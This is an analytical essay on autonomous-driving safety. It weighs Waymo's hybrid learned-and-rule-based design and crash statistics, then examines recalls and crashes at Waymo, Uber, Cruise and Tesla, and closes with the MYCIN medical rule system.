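Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes the learned part as a foundation model, a large network that the company adapts to several tasks. In the car, it has three components. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera images, radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser) to locate nearby objects. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. For example, this model can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane past it is clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

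Waymo trains the model end to end, sending error signals back through every component. The components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning develops during training. But the model also produces structured outputs that describe objects, their attributes and the elements of the road layout, and these supply the labels that explicit rules need.

The car also carries a detailed map. According to Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the car uses the map as one more input, like a memory. The map helps in poor visibility and frees computing power for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The map is explicit knowledge, although an AI system at Waymo keeps it up to date.

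An independent validation layer checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. It is a safety monitor that acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision, and Waymo calls it non-negotiable. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads the company's onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. His testimony supports the assurance claim, and few people have more experience with the question. However, he has a commercial interest in it because, as Axios points out, the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start.

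Other parts of the August post seem closer to Sutton's view than to Marcus's. Waymo has largely stopped writing rules for how to drive, though it still specifies what a car must never do. It has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. Even the validation layer is "AI-based", and uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. People may have written the limits, but learned components apparently help to judge whether a path respects them. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, justified relying on learning by saying that nobody can list a set of variables that would be enough to make a good driver.

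### Three serious crashes instead of 58

In June 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported on more than 220 million driverless miles through March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any injury. An update by Waymo (2026) on 24 September extended the count to 270 million miles, through June, and put the reductions at 95% and 82%. These are the rates behind the update, from the company's data page:

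| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The counts include every such crash, whoever caused it. The top row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small count, the 95% Poisson interval for the long-run average is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of 58 is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

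Waymo builds the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police crash reports and mileage estimates for the areas where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in each crash, not the crashes. When two people collide, two human drivers have crashed. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.
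3. For the any-injury row, it corrects for crashes that nobody reports. A federal study estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so the reported number is divided by 0.68.
4. It weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be lower, by 74%. The serious-injury and airbag rows do not use this correction.

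Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by insurers, corrected for the difference in reporting by removing the driverless-car crashes that a person would not have reported. They left the human figures unchanged (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). From 2021 to 2024, companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records from those years to 736 real crashes on public roads, read each description, and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymos without a driver, over about 50 million miles. The Waymos' rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% below.

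Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective. But their method shares few assumptions with Waymo's, and both found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, which makes that finding much more credible. The two methods agree less about the size of the difference. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample contained two crashes.

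In San Francisco, Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 police-reported injury crashes per million human miles there. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers a whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the busy streets where its taxis work. Waymo's injury crash rate is 76% lower than the human rate on the IIHS benchmark and 90% lower on its own, although the two comparisons also cover different periods. Waymo's benchmark is more sensible for a taxi service, but readers who see only the 90% figure can't tell how much it depends on that choice.

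### What the critics say

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected doubts from several independent researchers. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said that Waymos drive mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, so comparing them with human driving is unfair. That is a good objection to claims about driving in general, but it is weaker against Waymo's own comparison, which also excludes human driving on freeways. However, the human benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* adds that the cars have had trouble in bad weather, as when floodwater on a San Antonio road swept one away.

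Liu also said that outsiders lack the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download the crash reports, and that journalists who check how Waymo classifies crashes have occasionally found errors. The mileage is harder to check because Waymo supplies it voluntarily, and even the IIHS study depended on Waymo's figures.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, notes that robotaxis carry fewer people than ordinary taxis. A robotaxi spends about half its miles empty and half with one passenger, so it carries half a person on average. An ordinary taxi also carries a passenger half the time but always has a driver, so it averages one and a half people. Even if both crashed equally often, he would expect a third as much harm to the people inside the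 robotaxi. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. But an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, who aren't protected by empty seats, fell by 93%.

Koopman also objects that Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software, so a good average could hide a bad recent update. He suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars were passing stopped school buses, a fault that did not show up in the averages. Waymo replies that smaller samples would have less statistical power, which is true but does not solve the problem.

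Teoh and colleagues argue that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a car safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Comparing the car with that average is the right way to judge whether replacing today's traffic would prevent crashes. But a regulator who wants to know whether the car does what a careful driver would do needs the crash rate of careful drivers, which can't be calculated because nobody has recorded how many miles they drive.

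Deaths are too rare so far to support any conclusion, as Waymo says. Serious crashes are also so rare that using a different benchmark can reverse the result. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), a 2026 Hunter College report put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. In one of the three crashes behind this ratio, a Tesla hit a line of waiting cars at 98 miles per hour, and another car bumped an empty Waymo in the line. Miller is right to reject the report's conclusion, and the best reason is that three crashes are too few to support it. By the same calculation as before, the true ratio could be anything from about 0.3 to 4.4. The Waymo's lack of fault is a weaker reason, because human drivers also get hit at red lights and the statistics count those crashes too.

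### Which crashes disappeared

If explicit traffic rules prevent crashes, they should reduce crashes most where traffic law and physics make the right action clear. The data roughly fit this prediction. Waymos had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, from a predicted 169 to 88. The IIHS study found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A following-distance rule would have this effect because it governs only the gap ahead.

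A learned driving model would produce the same pattern, though, because it can't be distracted by a phone. It would also stop at red lights and keep its distance if its training examples showed that behavior. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file federal reports. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, and its results are consistent with Waymo's figures, but it can't be used to calculate crash rates or determine which part of a car's software prevented a crash.

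### The end-to-end competitors

Tesla and the British company Wayve have gone further towards a single learned model. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told a conference in 2025 that the company once used explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Suppose a cyclist wobbles along a narrow road. The car can cross a solid centre line to give her more room, or stay behind her and hold up traffic. A programmer would have to write rules that weigh her safety against the delay and the illegal manoeuvre, and then write more rules for children, tractors and horses. A network can learn the trade-off from how people drive.

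Elluswamy's reason is a strong argument against writing out a whole driving style as rules, and Waymo seems to agree. It is a weaker argument against a few hard limits, such as not accelerating into a wall, because setting them doesn't require weighing human values.

Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Understanding AI reports that both companies appeal to the bitter lesson and expect simple architectures to win as they grow. Yet Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", about which the company has published little. Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate their differences, and that Waymo's rivals do so partly to impress investors.

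The crash data do not allow a fair comparison between companies. IIHS noted in July 2026 that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for the others. A few figures for Tesla have appeared since then, but they are not enough to calculate its crash rate. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's robotaxis covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week in October, while Waymo still drove seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* counts eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver on board.

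Tesla has far more data on Full Self-Driving, the system in its customers' cars, which a person must supervise. Tesla says it has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a blogger critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the company's reports for January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles. Some of the rise may reflect harder driving, because the share of miles away from highways grew from 36% to 42%. Neither side's figure measures the learned model by itself, because an attentive supervisor prevents some of its crashes and one who trusts it too much may let others happen.

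### Why fleets cannot settle the matter

Even if Tesla published everything and its robotaxis turned out to crash twice as often as Waymo's, we could not tell how much of the difference came from the validation layer. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo adds lidar and radar and found that its models' perception was far better with all three. The two fleets also differ in the streets they serve, the cars they use and how long their developers have tested them. Similarly, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles helps when comparing driverless cars with human drivers, but that the result still depends on the benchmark, the geography and the operating conditions.

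Another difference is that a Waymo car in a confusing situation can request information from a person in a control centre. Waymo says this is partly why it could expand safely. An outside audit found that the remote assistance programme follows good industry practice, but nobody outside the company knows how often people help or what would have happened without them. Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that no safety claim is complete without this information. Tesla also uses remote operators, and Motorhead found five interventions by them in the latest federal reports.

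Waymo could reduce the uncertainty about its validation layer's effect without turning the layer off. It could publish how often the layer blocks a path, and replay those moments in simulation to see how many would have hurt someone. Neither of its two posts includes these numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the layer blocked ten paths per million miles and one in ten would have caused an injury. Without the layer, the injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.67. The layer would then be preventing more than half of the injury crashes the car would otherwise cause, but the car would still beat the human benchmark of 3.77 without it. If the layer blocked almost nothing, Waymo's record would be weak evidence about explicit constraints.

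### One driver, with and without rules

Researchers can use a simulator to compare a car's driving with and without safety rules, a test no company would run on the street. In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did this with a trained driving network called TFv6, which they froze so that it could not learn anything new. They added a guard that checks the network's commands just before they reach the car. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and sharp steering at speed.

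The rules turn a distance into a limit on the pedals. The guard represents throttle and brake as a single number from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). For a red light it first works out the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance to the stop line)

highest permitted command = (safe speed − current speed) ÷ a scaling speed

Suppose, for illustration, that the stop line is 18 metres away and the car can brake at 4 m/s². The safe speed is √144, or 12 m/s. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the scaling speed is 5 m/s, the highest permitted command is −0.6, which is firm braking. If the network outputs 0.3, a little throttle, the guard replaces it with −0.6. If the network outputs −0.8, the guard leaves it unchanged. The red-light rule also weakens when the perception system has low confidence in its reading of the light, which helps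 avoid sudden stops for a misread signal but gives less protection when perception is poor.

The obstacle rule handles uncertain perception more cleverly. One part uses the objects that the cameras have recognised, and the other uses radar to detect anything solid on the planned path, without having to identify it. In one test, the network drove towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped it. The radar part partly avoids the symbol grounding problem, because "something solid is in the way" is much easier to connect to a sensor than "deer" or "stop sign".

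The test routes came from Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator that average 219 metres each. The two routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training, while the other changes how the objects look and where they are placed. The researchers ran each route three times.

| | Familiar, network alone | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, network alone | Unfamiliar, with guard |
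|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The driving score measures progress along the route, with a penalty for each infraction. The guard slightly worsened driving where the network already drove well and improved it in unfamiliar scenes, as one would want from a safety constraint. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%.

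With the guard, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by five to eight percentage points. On Bench2Drive, another set of tests, the network alone failed on 1.0% of routes and the guarded version on 5.2%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues object that the usual driving score treats a stalled car much like a crashed one. They are right that the two should count differently, but a stalled car can still cause harm. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, no permitted command was left and the guard stopped the car, because it can reject a plan but cannot produce a better one.

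The experiment comes much closer to isolating the effect of explicit rules than any fleet comparison does, but it tested only one network in one simulator. The researchers ran only the guarded version and took the scores for the network alone from a public leaderboard. On the unfamiliar routes, the fall in pedestrian collisions would be only from about 19 runs to nine. The biggest omission is a version that simply drives more slowly. A cautious speed limit applied regardless of lights or pedestrians would also have reduced collisions, so without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the content of the rules.

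Two entries on the same leaderboard read the true positions of everything from the simulator, so they need no perception. On the unfamiliar routes, a learned planner called PlanT 2.0 completed 58.0% cleanly, while PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, completed 95.3%. This partly supports the use of explicit knowledge, since the rules performed almost as well when the scenery changed. But that version of PDM-Lite came from Fail2Drive itself, so the people who supplied it knew which hazards it would face. Cars on real streets also don't receive a perfect list of what surrounds them.

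## Why do vehicles with explicit rules still fail?

A car can be programmed with the correct traffic rule and still break it. Its sensors, or a person helping it, may give it wrong information, or another rule may take priority. Sometimes the rule is wrong or missing, or a rule may trigger a response that causes harm. Waymo's trouble with school buses is the most instructive case, because the law is simple and the company had to explain the fault to a regulator.

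### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, crossing in front of the bus near students who were getting off and continuing past the stop arm on the other side. This account comes from *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

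Most of the evidence comes from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News. The district's 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), counts 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place.

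The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets during school bus hours, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). The count of illegal passes of stopped school buses reached 20 by 1 December (CBS News, 2025, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*) and 24 in January (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). By early March it was 25, and no car had hit a child near a bus (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

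### The courtesy that overrode the law

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025 and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. From mid-September, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

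The feature that made cars clear the way had not caused this behaviour until a new software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new predictions triggered the feature during stops for school buses.

The car relied on a doubtful prediction that it was in the way. Its order of priority was also wrong, because the law required it to stay even if it was in the way. Waymo's remedy puts waiting for a bus with active signals ahead of clearing the way. Fixing the priority is better than improving the predictions because it works no matter how often the predictions are wrong.

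The old priority had caused little harm only because its condition was rarely met at a school bus. Suppose, to use invented figures, that cars wrongly classified themselves as in the way at one bus stop in 100,000 before the release and at one in 1,000 afterwards. Violations would become a hundred times as common even though nobody had changed the rule. Engineers who retest only the component they changed will miss this kind of fault.

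The recall report does not say whether the courtesy feature is written code or learned behaviour, and it does not mention Waymo's validation layer, which should have blocked these illegal paths. The layer may have had no check for school buses, or it may have relied on the same mistaken judgement as the rest of the system. Until Waymo explains this, the case seriously weakens the claim that the layer reliably catches the rest of the system's mistakes.

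The software fault also does not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The district's count starts in August. Few cars had the new release by mid-September, so any violation before then must have had another cause.

### A wrong answer from a person

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker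 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, four of them before the worker replied.

This was a human error, unlike the fault behind the recall. The car had the right rule and followed it until a person gave it incorrect information, so assigning the symbol-grounding problem to a person did not solve it.

The design was still partly at fault, because one remote worker's answer was enough to let the car proceed. Texas law requires a driver to wait until the bus moves, and sensors can detect a moving bus more reliably than they can interpret its lights. A car that waited for movement would not have needed the worker's answer. It would sometimes get stuck behind a parked bus, but it could ask for help after a few minutes, when the students would probably be gone.

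The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It has not explained why the worker said no, what the video showed, or whether other drivers passing the bus had any influence. It is also unclear how the car's own software interpreted the signals, and whether the car would have stayed stopped if nobody had replied. Five weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance at school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

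### Did the repair work?

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of them because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after that date. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will examine whether the update was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead to another recall, but NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

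Austin's figures partly support Waymo's reply. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, five more by mid-January (roughly one per school week), and only one more by early March. The numbers are small, and nobody has published how much Waymo drove near schools in each period, but the counts suggest that the November update did little in Austin and that something later worked better. In December, Waymo collected data on the district's buses to improve how its cars recognise their signals.

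But most of NHTSA's later incidents cannot have come from Austin. Even if all five violations after 5 November also fell after the 17th, only 11 of the 25 came after the repair. NHTSA's majority must therefore include incidents elsewhere or incidents that never led to a ticket. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. A lack of citations is also weak evidence in cities whose buses have no cameras, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

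Whether the cars are worse than people around stopped school buses is also disputed. Waymo said in December that the update had made them better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Philip Koopman estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Settling the question would require knowing how many times Waymos encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked the company for that number in December 2025, but it is not public.

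The school district compares repeat offences instead. About 98% of the drivers it ticketed in the autumn did not get a second ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning", as its police department's assistant chief told The Texas Tribune. The comparison is partly unfair, because a whole fleet has many more chances to reoffend than one person does. But all the cars run the same software, so Waymo should treat a ticket for one as a warning about all of them.

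### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found failures in the facts the system relied on, the rules it followed and the way it responded.

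The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other". The software used the label to predict movement. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and treated an unidentified object as stationary. *Blind Spot* explains that each new label also made the software discard her earlier positions. As a result, although she walked steadily across the road for several seconds, the software did not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

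The correct label might not have been enough because, according to Smart Cities Dive, Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They had in effect used the traffic code, which sets out what people should do, to predict what people would do.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited one second. Uber had programmed this pause because the system often raised false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human supervisor time to act. At 40 mph (18 m/s), the car covered about 18 of the remaining 21 metres during the pause. Firm braking at 7 m/s² over the whole distance would not have prevented the collision, but it could have cut the impact speed by more than half.

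After the pause, the rules allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the car began to slow gently and sounded an alert. The hard-braking rule might make sense for choosing between braking and steering, but it does not account for the lower risk of death in a slower impact.

The plan relied on the supervisor, who was watching a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, so when the software made its mistake, there was no independent check to protect the pedestrian.

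### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

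According to Cruise's recall report, the software misread the collision as a side impact. It treated moving out of traffic as the safe response, which is sensible after a light side impact. Engineers at Exponent, a consulting firm that Cruise hired, found that the woman's legs were still visible to a side camera but that the car did not keep tracking her. The rule to pull over lacked the condition that nobody is under or against the car, which the car's sensors would have had trouble checking.

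Fallback responses in general carry this hazard because they run when something has already gone wrong, which is when the system's picture of its surroundings is most likely to be inaccurate.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a crash like this. Staying still can also cause harm. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, whose driver had to find another route. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay did not significantly hinder the response. Crushing someone is usually worse than blocking a street, so a good fallback rule should keep a car still whenever it may have hit a person.

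Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving would be very unlikely to reveal a fault that rare. An engineer could have found it sooner by asking what would happen if each fallback were triggered by false information.

### Tesla's rolling stops, 2022

In the Uber and Cruise crashes, the software misunderstood the scene, whereas Tesla designed its software to allow rolling stops. From October 2020, a function in the test version of Full Self-Driving let cars pass through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to Tesla's recall report, the function allowed this only if visibility was good, the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

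Tesla's rolling-stop function let cars pass some stop signs without fully stopping. US traffic law requires a full stop, so cars using it broke the law even when every sensor reading was correct. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. A safety monitor that compared the cars' behavior with Tesla's own specification would have detected no fault, because the cars met that specification.

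Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there was no safety issue. Many human drivers also roll through empty junctions. But the function relied on the car detecting nobody, and the car could miss someone who was there. A full stop adds a few seconds and gives the sensors more time to detect people before the car enters the junction.

### Four kinds of failure

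Three later Waymo recalls, all from 2026, show that the school bus case was not an isolated failure. In April, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross but responded wrongly, slowing down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this defect.

In April and May, Waymos drove into freeway construction zones. On one day in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven passed between the cones marking a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

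*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they did not reliably stay stopped for police hand signals. A police officer's signal overrides the traffic light, but *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* (Hogan) lists questions that written rules rarely answer. For example, the car may lose sight of the officer, or the person waving it through a red light may not be an officer.

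| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | clearing the way outranked waiting, and new predictions triggered it | wrong rule, probably also wrong facts |
| Waymo, school bus, 12 January 2026 | a remote worker said the signals were not active | wrong facts |
| Waymo, flooded road | the car slowed when it should have stopped | wrong rule |
| Waymo, freeway construction | the car missed the closure or put other hazards first | wrong facts, wrong rule or both |
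| Uber, Tempe | changing labels; no allowance for crossing outside a crosswalk; a pause before braking | wrong facts, missing rule, harmful fallback |
| Cruise, San Francisco | the car took a person underneath it for a side impact and pulled over | wrong facts, harmful fallback |
| Tesla, rolling stops | the written behaviour broke the law | wrong rule |

Wrong facts contribute to most of these failures, and adding rules does not correct those facts. A new rule can even make failures more likely if the vehicle has difficulty sensing the condition that triggers it.

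Several of the wrong rules, such as making way for a bus or avoiding hazards on a freeway, were reasonable by themselves but ranked badly against other aims. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly, because n rules form n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and the 243 rules that Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote for street scenes make 29,403. Most pairs never conflict, but someone has to find the ones that do and decide which rule takes priority. A solver can check whether two rules about labels contradict each other, but it can't determine whether a car should put courtesy before caution unless someone has already specified that ranking.

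### Are faults in explicit rules easier to repair?

Despite these failures, defenders of explicit rules can argue that written rules make faults easier to find and correct. The school bus recall partly supports them. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and every car had the update by 17 November, eight weeks after the incident. The engineers could describe the fault in one sentence that a regulator, a school district or a parent can understand. A company whose car ran on a single network might only have been able to say that it had added more examples of school buses to the training data.

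Tesla's rolling stops support the reply more strongly. Tesla could list the exact conditions under which its cars broke the law and switch the function off. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 40 mph, a car travels over 70 metres in that time, which is enough to stop even with moderate braking. But this was Uber's own account, and it is much easier to correct software for a crash that has already happened than for future crashes.

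What happened after these repairs counts against the reply. Waymo corrected the priority it had identified, but its cars kept passing school buses. In June 2026, it updated its software to recognise freeway construction zones better and give them more priority, but Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide. Tesla had to issue another recall in February 2023, covering 362,758 cars, and the listed faults again included entering junctions with stop signs without a full stop.

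Engineers can often repair a rule in days, but a vehicle's behaviour also depends on perception, predictions, remote workers and every other rule that applies at the same time. In the school bus case, the trigger was a change in prediction, and a readable rule helps least there. Koopman expects systems that rely on end-to-end learning to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, since a stop sign on a bus means something different from a stop sign on a post. If he is right, a lasting repair may come from better training and tests designed around school buses, and the written priority would solve only part of the problem.

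The traffic law was more useful than any rule inside the car. Because the law is clear about what a driver must do, a camera on a bus could record each violation, and the school district could see within weeks that the first repair had not stopped them. The district could have done the same with a fully learned car. This supports the part of the assurance claim about showing others whether a system is safe, which requires a precise rule outside the car and someone with a reason to check whether the car follows it. Waymo's engineers had both the law and recordings from their own cars, yet a media report from Atlanta led NHTSA to open its investigation.

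## Does explicit medical knowledge make diagnosis and treatment advice safer?

Explicit knowledge makes medical advice safer when the danger is easy to state in advance, such as a dose above a known limit. It does much less to prevent the most common serious error of current medical language models, omitting a test or treatment that the patient needs. It also helps only if doctors act on it, and they dismiss most warnings from prescribing software.

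### Six hundred rules for infections

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria likely to be causing a severe infection and recommended antibiotics. It learned nothing from data. Its developers worked out about 600 rules with the help of specialists. A typical rule, slightly simplified, is:

*If the sample comes from blood, the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative (it does not hold a standard stain), and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is Pseudomonas.*

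MYCIN worked backwards from a question to the facts, a method known as backward chaining:

1. It began with a goal, such as identifying the organism.
2. It found every rule whose conclusion concerned that goal.
3. It treated each condition in those rules as a new goal and looked for rules that could settle it.
4. When no rule could settle a condition, it asked the doctor.
5. It combined the evidence from all the rules whose conditions held.

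Each conclusion had a certainty factor between −1 (false) and 1 (true). When two rules supported the same conclusion, with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them like this:

combined certainty = x + y − x × y

If another rule supported *Pseudomonas* with a factor of 0.5, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.7. The formula treats the two rules as separate evidence, so it exaggerates the certainty if both depend on the same fact. A doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would display the rules it had used.

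*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them.

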